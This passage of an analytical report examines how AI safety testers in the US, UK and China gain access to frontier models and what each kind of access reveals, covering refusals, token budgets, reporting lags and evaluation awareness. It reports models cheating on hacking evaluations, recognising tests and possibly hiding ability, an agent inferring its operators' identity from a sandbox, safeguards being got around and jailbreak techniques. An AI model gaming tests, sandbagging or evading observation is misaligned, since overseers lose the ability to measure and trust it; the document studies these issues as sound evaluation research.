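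Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The rule covers any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore can't become a customer, even though Anthropic serves Singapore. Anthropic was worried that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the security services, and that they could use Claude to train competing models. The rule depends on ownership rather than purpose, so it applies equally to safety laboratories and rival developers.

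Chinese testers have gained access despite these limits. Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 hacking tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after announcing the ownership rule. The team could have reached it through a reseller, a relay service or a partner abroad, among other routes. Some routes have been legitimate. In 2024, for example, Microsoft said business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its data centres in other countries.

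But informal access is a poor basis for a testing programme. The developer can close the account halfway through a study, and the group can hardly complain. A relay service could pass off a cheaper model as the one the group paid for, and the group would have trouble noticing. A Chinese group also can't expect American developers to turn off their filters, as they do for UK AISI.

Chinese groups, however, have the same depth of access to American open-weight models as CAISI has to GLM-5.2. Fudan ran Meta's Llama on its own machines for its self-replication study, and any Chinese laboratory can download OpenAI's gpt-oss and retrain it.

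### The June order and the models for vetted users

The US government can restrict access much more abruptly than a company's terms of service do. The order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, was an export control. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and as the company described it, made no distinction between British and Chinese citizens.

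The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users "globally" the next day. Anthropic didn't mention China, but its regional rules were still in place, so "globally" presumably meant the countries it already served.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone in a supported country can buy access to Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A tester with access only to Fable 5 can therefore examine its safeguards but can't directly measure the underlying model's hacking ability.

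When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users get a notice when this happens, but an automated test that ignored the notices would record some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Mythos 5.1 also started with a restricted set of customers, and that the US government wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. While a model is restricted like this, testers in any country cannot do ordinary post-release testing. Universities in Toronto and Shanghai would both need the developer's approval, although the one in Toronto is more likely to get it.

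American companies can still test Chinese models freely. Anthropic did so in its dispute with the government, which began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. A Chinese developer facing a similar accusation couldn't lawfully sign up for Claude to make the comparison.

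### Could China close its models to foreign testers?

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The commerce ministry has led the talks since June 2026, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu have taken part. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. As of July, officials had decided nothing and published no regulation.

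Foreign testers could still get the strongest Chinese weights after October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and foreigners can download them from Hugging Face, an American platform. Any controls China had in place by then didn't stop the release. New controls also couldn't affect copies CAISI already has on its servers.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for many testers. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, and running the model would take more. A government institute can rent enough chips for that, but many university groups can't.

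Washington has been considering restrictions on Chinese models too, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A ban on using them in business needn't stop CAISI from testing them, but it could reduce the number of private American testers who do.

### Jurisdiction, trust or habit?

One explanation is that early access depends on which country a developer answers to and whom it trusts, and has little to do with how testers in each country prefer to work. CAISI's behaviour supports this, since it negotiates access with Anthropic but downloads Z.ai's models as any member of the public can, and uses many of the same tests on both. Z.ai gave Chinese universities and security firms early access to GLM-5.3, and press reports named no foreign institute among the partners. In September, the White House asked American companies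 to make UK AISI wait, which also fits this explanation.

But jurisdiction can't be the whole explanation. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are in the same country as Moonshot and DeepSeek but mostly test models that are already public, and UK AISI has received American models early. Being in the same country as a developer doesn't help much if no institution has the job of asking for early access. Britain and the US created institutes with that job, while CnAISDA's founders intended it for a different purpose.

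Like CnAISDA's members, the institutes have less reason to ask Chinese developers for early access when the weights will soon be public. There is no public record of UK AISI or CAISI asking a Chinese developer for an unreleased model, or of a Chinese developer refusing. The institutes' lack of early access is therefore weak evidence of distrust.

Closed Chinese models would be a better test of the explanation, because foreign institutes couldn't get the weights by waiting. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao are closed, and neither is among the models in CAISI's and UK AISI's published reports on Chinese AI. To test such models in depth, the institutes would need the developer's cooperation, and it is hard to guess whether a Chinese company would agree or Beijing would allow it.

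## What can each kind of access reveal about a model?

Testers reach models through a public API with the safeguards on, through an API with some safeguards switched off by agreement, or by downloading the weights. A public API shows what customers get. Switching off some safeguards gives testers a closer view of what the model itself can do. With the weights, they can also find out what the model could do if someone else modified it.

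| | Public API, safeguards on | API, safeguards reduced by agreement | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Both the model and the filters can refuse | Filters off, sometimes a version without refusal training | The tester can remove them |
| Visible reasoning | Sometimes only a summary | In full, if the developer agrees | In full |
| Tools and agent software | The tester's own, within the developer's rules | The tester's own | The tester's own |
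| Further training | Sometimes, as a paid service | Only if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Internal measurements | Few or none | Only if the developer agrees | Any |
| Rate limits | Yes | Negotiable | Only the tester's hardware |
| Account bans | Possible | Unlikely while the agreement lasts | Impossible |
| Unannounced changes | Possible | The developer can hold a version fixed | None, because the files stay the same |
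| Computing cost | A price per use | Negotiable | The tester buys or rents chips |

The middle column varies with each agreement.

### What a refusal hides

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 hacking tasks through a public API. The model solves 30, tries and fails at 20, and refuses the other 50. Its score is 30%, but the tester doesn't know how it would have done on the 50 tasks it refused. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 30%, if it failed all 50, to 80%, if it solved them all.

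If a model solves a share *s* of all tasks and refuses a share *r*, its success rate without refusals would be *s* + *rx*, where *x* is the share of the refused tasks it would have solved. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, that success rate could be anywhere from *s* to *s* + *r*.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the refused tasks are as hard as the rest. The model solved 30 of the 50 tasks it tried, so *x* is 0.6. The success rate without refusals is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 60%, which is twice the measured score.

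That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the model mostly refuses advanced attacks, the refused tasks are probably harder and 60% is too high. But some models seem to react to wording more than difficulty. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose. For a model like that, the refused tasks may be no harder than the others.

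A low score through a guarded API can't show that a capability is absent, because the model may refuse tasks it could solve. If a model solves 2% of tasks and refuses 95%, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. It could be higher still with more time or better tools, which might let the model solve some of the tasks it tried and failed.

Refusals can also be hard to count. A model may give a deliberately vague answer, or the developer may pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If a tester records these cases as ordinary failures, *r* will be too small and the range too narrow.

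The 30% score is still accurate for ordinary users. A customer who sends the same tasks from the same kind of account should see about 30 solved, and anyone who wants to know whether the safeguards work needs that number. The score is a weaker guide to what a determined attacker could get, because an attacker will look for a jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

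Refusals are also becoming a bigger obstacle for testers. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If a model refused hacking tasks at those rates, the range of possible success rates would widen from 59 percentage points to 91.5. Higher refusal rates protect the public better, but testers with only public API access learn less about what the model can do.

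OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A research group that sends thousands of hacking tasks could easily look like one of those accounts. In that case, its results might not match what an ordinary customer gets either.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. When a model hardly ever refuses, a tester using the public API can learn almost as much as one testing it with the safeguards off, so negotiated access is most useful for models with the strongest safeguards.

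### A break-in with the safeguards off

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest cyber range. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals were much less likely to hide what the models could do.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building and securing it. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, contains a weak route planted for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has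 to discover an unintended way in.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those figures made the headlines, but its typical run took about three times as long.

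The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but 12 runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming, though, because UK AISI had expected the network to stay difficult for some time.

As well as applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. UK AISI described this as "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. The public version would probably have refused a tester's requests long before this behaviour appeared.

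Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes several weaknesses in the test. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they effectively started with a foothold inside the network, though without login credentials. The next version will separately test attacks from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

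Zero Energy also had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives a model less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

These weaknesses make it hard to estimate how the models would do against a real company. They matter less for comparing the three models, assuming all three had the same head start. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the Astra models' success, which proves that they can do the task in that environment. Sol may have failed only because the tester didn't get the best out of it. According to Thesis9, the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

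UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top tier of the company's scale for cyber risk. A tester with only the public version would have struggled to check that rating. But a test with the safeguards off can't show how well the safeguards work. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. It had planned a similar split for the first Astra, according to CADE Project's *OpenAI limits new Astra model after classifying cyber risk as critical*.

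### The same model with a bigger budget

Turning off a model's safeguards isn't enough to bring out everything it can do, because testers also limit how long it can work, often by setting a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the results of running the same models with small and large budgets.

The institute measures a hacking task's length by how long it would take a skilled human, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

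Larger budgets don't help every model or every kind of task. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results, because many models got stuck early. UK AISI and Irregular found that since November 2025, recent models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks. On a test of medical questions, more budget made little difference. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

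A low token cap can distort comparisons between models because newer models gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI estimated that recent progress in hacking was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task than when it allowed 2.5 million. Even if every model gets the same small budget, the newest ones may look closer in ability to the others than they are.

The budget for each attempt may have affected Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking results. On CyBench, Liu and colleagues saw "a distinct capability ceiling" on challenges requiring long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also found that models often succeeded at the first try or not at all, and seldom recovered from errors. On their separate practice targets, they stopped each attempt after 80 or 150 steps. UK AISI's findings suggest that some recent models would have got further with a larger budget, though steps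 and tokens aren't the same and nobody has published a direct comparison.

*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger inference budgets, repeated chances to submit an answer, and "context compaction", which shortens the record of earlier work so that a model can continue. A tester needs no special access to use these methods, only money and suitable agent software.

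Token costs add up quickly. A set like UK AISI's July 2026 tests of open-weight models, with 70 short tasks and five attempts at each, would use at most about 0.9 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, but up to 17.5 billion with a limit of 50 million. Many attempts would finish early, so the real totals would be lower. Longer tasks need far more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

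### Working from a customer account

Scores can be too high as well as too low. Testers usually report a pass rate, such as the share of tasks a model solved at least once in five attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that pass rates show what a model achieved but not how. Cheating or a bug in the test software can affect the result. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

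Testers can catch much of this by reading the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did. Charnock and colleagues argue that the model's full written reasoning is especially useful because it can show whether the model refused, deliberately underperformed or couldn't do the task. Some developers show public customers only a summary of that reasoning, which could easily leave out the sentence in which the model decides not to try.

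Rate limits make rare behaviour hard to find. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000. Even if a group could pay that, the study might take months under the developer's rate limits.

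The developer may also notice what the group is doing and close its account. This is especially likely with dangerous-capability evaluations, because their prompts look like the misuse that account checks are meant to catch. An agreement with the developer largely removes this risk while the agreement is in force.

If a developer adjusts a filter halfway through a study without announcing it, the tester may not notice that the two halves cover different products. Shanghai AI Laboratory partly guarded against this by choosing a dated version of GPT-5.2, marked 11 December 2025. A date can identify the model but not the filters around it, which the developer may update separately. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to have lasting access to the same version so that others can repeat their tests. Anyone who keeps a copy of downloaded weights already has that access.

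### What the weights add

Testers who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, train it further and measure what happens inside it as it runs. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has described having this kind of access to a closed model, so a university in Shanghai can examine GLM-5.3 more deeply than UK AISI is known to have examined GPT-6.2 Astra.

Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which tests that altered a model's internal workings uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompts had missed. Prompts are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Even a complete description of the training data wouldn't make up for a lack of access to the model's internals.

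Testers who can train a model further can check whether its protections last. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked well, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. A tester who could not train the models further would have seen only that the filtering worked well. Tse and colleagues had rated filtering among the most durable protections for open-weight models. The protein models are a different kind of AI from GLM-5.3, but the finding is a good reason to test such protections instead of assuming they will last.

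A hosted service may have filters that the downloaded weights lack, as with the DeepSeek model that Concordia AI tested, but comparing the two can mislead if other settings also differ. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on its developer's service, where the provider's filter was on, to the official weights running on another company's servers without a filter. Reasoning mode was on in the first case and off in the second, so the filter may not be the cause of any difference in behavior. Running the weights with reasoning on and then off would help separate the two effects.

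Using this freedom takes a lot of hardware. Even in Agarwal's compressed form, at about half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Just holding the model would require at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fully retraining a model in the usual way takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, which would fill 560 such chips. Lighter forms of training need much less memory but still require a working copy of the model.

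US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, which makes this harder for Chinese groups. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models and presumably has far more computing power than a typical university team, but it ran its experiment on resistance to manipulation on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, not on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that it also tested. Cost may have been the reason, although a smaller model is also more convenient for a first experiment.

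A shortage of skilled staff could be just as serious. At the median cost, UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000. Building the range was the expensive part, because it took five months of specialist work. A group with GLM-5.3's weights and plenty of chips but no comparable range couldn't find out whether the model can break into a hardened network. It could still study the model's internals, but it would need staff who know what to look for.

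### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do.

In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, published evaluation-awareness scores for several Chinese models. It adapted a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at nearly 80%, so evaluation awareness is not unique to Chinese models.

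Exactly what the percentages measure is less clear. The Next Web describes Kimi's 60% as the share of cases in which the model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. The announcement for a talk on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, says only that Kimi "exhibited evaluation awareness" in 60% of test instances. The difference matters because a model that recognises a test is much more worrying if it also changes its behaviour.

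DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised that a test was fictional, but it didn't consistently act on this. The researchers attributed its low score of 17% to weaker reasoning ability, not to a principled refusal to game the test. If they are right, the score is not very reassuring, because a later and more capable DeepSeek model could score much higher.

Other researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. This suggests that some models behave well in tests partly because they know they are being tested.

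*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* found much smaller effects. The researchers compared answers whose reasoning mentioned a test with answers whose reasoning didn't, and also edited the reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The overall effect was very limited, though a few models shifted moderately on particular benchmarks. The models may have settled on an answer before they mentioned the test. They may also have noticed a test without mentioning it, in which case neither method would fully capture the effect.

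Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model more cautious. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* points out that a model may agree to a harmful request more readily if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. For example, a model might attack a network it believes is simulated but refuse to attack a real one.

Awareness of being tested is therefore a bigger problem for some tests than for others. A model that broke into Zero Energy was able to do so, whether or not it realised the company was invented. A good result on a test of honesty or obedience is easier to doubt, because the model may have behaved well for the tester. A low score on a hacking test is also doubtful if the model had a reason to hide its ability.

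A tester's access makes a big difference to detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. With a public API, a tester can run a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same test and compare the results. If the API provides the model's full reasoning, the tester can also search it for remarks about being tested, which a summary may leave out.

An agreement with the developer can fill that gap by giving evaluators the full reasoning. The developer's own test transcripts would help too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, Apollo Research raised the concern that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have affected the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports could help outsiders tell good behaviour from a reaction to the test.

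Access to a model's internals reveals more because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* presents a way to find signs of test awareness inside a model. A tester who can find such a signal may also be able to weaken it, repeat the test and see whether the behaviour changes. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6. For a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.5, an outside tester would need the developer's permission.

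Testers with any kind of access can also give the model fewer clues. In April 2026 UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

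## How late do findings about released models arrive?

Even a tester with excellent access to a model can publish too late for the result to be very useful. The reporting lag is the number of days from a model's public release to the publication of a test result. Chinese research groups often take two to five months. CAISI and UK AISI have published results on Chinese models within a week, but have sometimes taken much longer.

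### The age of the models in Shanghai's report

Shanghai AI Laboratory published version 1.5 of its risk report on 15 February 2026. Three of the 13 models that Liu and colleagues tested have a release or version date in their names. Going by those dates, the report came 49 days after Doubao Seed 1.8, 66 days after GPT-5.2 and 163 days after Kimi K2 0905. A date in a name can mark an update to a model that was already public, in which case the true lag is longer.

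The other ten names give no exact day, but the month in which each developer launched its model is enough for an estimate.

| Launched | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Doubao Seed 1.8, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 | 49 to 66 days |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | About 3 months |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 0905 | About 5 months |
| August 2025 | Seed-OSS-36B | About 6 months |
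| July 2025 | Grok 4, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | About 7 months |
| June 2025 | Hunyuan-A13B | Almost 8 months |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | About 11 months |

The median lag is about five months. Liu and colleagues finished their evaluations on 31 January and published 15 days later, so little of the lag was writing time. Most of it came from including old models, which they had reason to do because they wanted several generations and a range of sizes, from 27 billion parameters to a trillion.

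They still left out Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, obvious candidates that were both public well before the cut-off. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and the AI Safety Newsletter had covered Claude Opus 4.5 as a new model alongside Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 came out too late for the team to include it; miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives its release date as February 2026.

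The self-replication results were even older. They covered only models from the July 2025 list, so the lag was at least 220 days for every model.

Liu and colleagues justify updating their report partly by citing METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability had been doubling about every seven months, or 213 days. On that trend, the task length that the best models can handle grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/213) during a lag of *L* days. The increase is 17% for the Doubao result, 70% for Kimi K2 and slightly more than 100% for the self-replication tests. An old result can still be correct about the model it covers, but it becomes a poor guide to what the best models can do.

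### Concordia AI's reports

Concordia AI issues its risk reports by calendar quarter, so the lag for each model depends on when in the quarter it came out. It announced its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May, 59 days after the quarter ended. If the report covered releases from the whole quarter, the lag for a model released on 1 January was 148 days.

Concordia AI's report on a single DeepSeek model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), wasn't much faster. It came out on 26 November, 105 days after the date in the model's name. DeepSeek commissioned the work, so a lack of cooperation probably didn't cause the delay. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails, in five risk areas.

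Concordia AI concluded that the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It had compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by late November Moonshot and OpenAI had released stronger models. The delay doesn't weaken this conclusion, because the newer models put DeepSeek further behind, but it could have made a finding that DeepSeek was ahead out of date.

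### Are the American and British testers faster?

The US and UK institutes usually publish findings quickly when they test one Chinese model at a time. CAISI published its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro seven days after the date in that version's name, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also took seven days. But CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, covered R1 about eight months after its release.

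The US and UK institutes had no known agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot, so waiting for a public release doesn't by itself explain the Chinese evaluators' long delays. The amount of work matters more, since the Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, while Liu and colleagues tested many models in several risk areas.

Findings can also arrive late when the evaluator works with the developer. METR partnered with the developers on its reports about OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It published the first on 12 September 2024, the day the model launched, but the other two came out 86 and 132 days after their models were released.

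| Tester | Model | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o1-preview | 0 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 31 |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | GPT-5.2 | 66 |
| METR | GPT-4o | 86 |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 105 |
| METR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 132 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Kimi K2 0905 | 163 |

### How long do testers get before release?

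Testers who get early access to a model often have less than the 20 business days, or four weeks, in the EU's Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, using existing tests and basic attacks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked developers about the longest period of continuous access they gave any outside tester before release. The answers for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 come from an earlier edition of its index. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues give the figure as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another.

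| Model | Longest outside access | Did it reach 20 business days? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | No |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Possibly |
| Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | Yes |

These are maximums, so other testers of the same model may have had less time. At least some of the testing behind the Gemini figure took place after the public could use the model, because Google's testers used "Preview 05-06", a version developers could already reach through the public API.

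Periods don't seem to have grown much since. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, two companies reported a longest period of more than two weeks but no more than three, based on the survey's scale.

A long test period doesn't prove that a company is careful. xAI gave outside testers the most time with Grok 4 but didn't name them, and the institute's reviewers gave xAI an F overall in 2026. Staffing can also limit testing. OpenAI offered METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

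Z.ai's answers seem to conflict. In the earlier edition, it reported that CAICT had tested GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues", using a version without refusal training. In 2026 it said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The newer questionnaire still listed GLM-4.6, but other companies answered about later models, so Z.ai may have done the same. It may also not have counted CAICT's work as a test for dangerous capabilities.

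### Mythos Preview: results before the public had the model

In April 2026, UK AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview, six days after Anthropic announced the model. At the time, only organisations that Anthropic selected could use it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working exploits without human guidance. It was also the first model to beat UK AISI's smaller simulated company network.

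The reporting lag is hard to define because Mythos Preview was not open to the public. A better reference point is 9 June, when Anthropic publicly launched Mythos Preview's successor, Fable 5. UK AISI had published its results at least 40 days earlier, which gave companies some time to patch their systems.

UK AISI needed early access to do this, but Anthropic's decision to restrict the model mattered just as much. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on its public API on the day of the announcement, the report would have come six days after release, about the same lag as the joint report on Kimi K3.

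### Early tests with late or missing results

A tester can examine a model before release and publish its findings long afterwards, or never. UK AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan lists its own report on the model under 17 November, so UK AISI's report came out at least two weeks after the launch. OpenAI's customers couldn't have seen the UK AISI results before they were published, though OpenAI might have.

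Companies have a lot of control over whether test results are published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from the pre-release period. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries and has the final say over them. But OpenAI also said that some testers prefer to keep their full findings private, as with some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI.

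UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and presents what the institute calls "a selection of aggregated testing results". For example, the institute reported that in 2024 it first tested a model that outscored people with biology PhDs on its private questions. Such findings help readers follow the trend but are much less useful to a hospital or software company deciding whether to adopt a particular model.

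### What does a late result cost?

A developer can still fix a model that runs behind an API, so a late finding mostly prolongs exposure to the flaw. Publishing in 30 days instead of 60 would halve the time before the public learns of it. The developer may also replace the model before the report appears, leaving readers with a finding about a model they can no longer use.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, whether a report comes out on day 7 or day 163. Delay still matters for defenders, who lose time to prepare, and for companies deciding whether to build on the model. More copies also spread in the meantime.

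Concordia AI's DeepSeek report illustrates both cases. The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to its defences. Extra guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. DeepSeek can strengthen those guardrails on its own service, but not on downloaded copies.

For an open-weight model, publishing a result before the weights are released matters far more than publishing a late report a few weeks sooner. The seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 fitted into the 10 to 14 days that Z.ai and Moonshot have left between launching a model and publishing its weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory's report would have come too late even for a model launched on the last day of its evaluations, because the writing took 15 days.

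### What do testers gain by waiting?

One advantage of testing a model after release is having more time. A group testing a public model can build a new test, find a bug in it and run everything again. Liu and colleagues added 17 more complex scenarios to their hacking benchmark for version 1.5. A tester with one week of access would need to have such tests working before that week began.

Testers who work after release also examine the version that people use. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety evaluations and release. Those changes may well have been harmless, but a tester who had only the earlier version couldn't confirm that. A longer test period before release can make this worse, because the developer has more time to change the model while outsiders test the old copy.

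The third gain comes from repeating the same measurements. Concordia AI found the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. Its first quarterly report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. The top score on a test of cyberattack knowledge had also risen from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. An institute can't find patterns like these by testing a single unreleased model for a week, but it could by running the same tests on every model it receives.

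None of these gains requires a tester to skip the pre-release test, and UK AISI does both.

### Do closed models give enough warning?

Webster points out that new dangers usually appear first in American closed models. This also helps justify late testing, because a late report on a closed model can still arrive before an open-weight model catches up.

Findings about a released model can arrive early enough to give warning of a later model with similar capabilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its GPT-5.2 results 66 days after that model's release, so readers had 121 days of warning before GLM-5.2 came out. In general, the warning time is the time between the two releases minus the reporting lag.

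But the margin is small and can disappear. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so a report with a lag of 163 days (more than five months) could arrive after an open-weight model has caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to catch up with an earlier American model on one general index. With a gap that short, a 66-day lag would leave only 27 days of warning.

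The warning also covers little besides capability, so someone still has to test the open-weight model for its own weaknesses, preferably before its weights are public.

### Does testing before release come too late as well?

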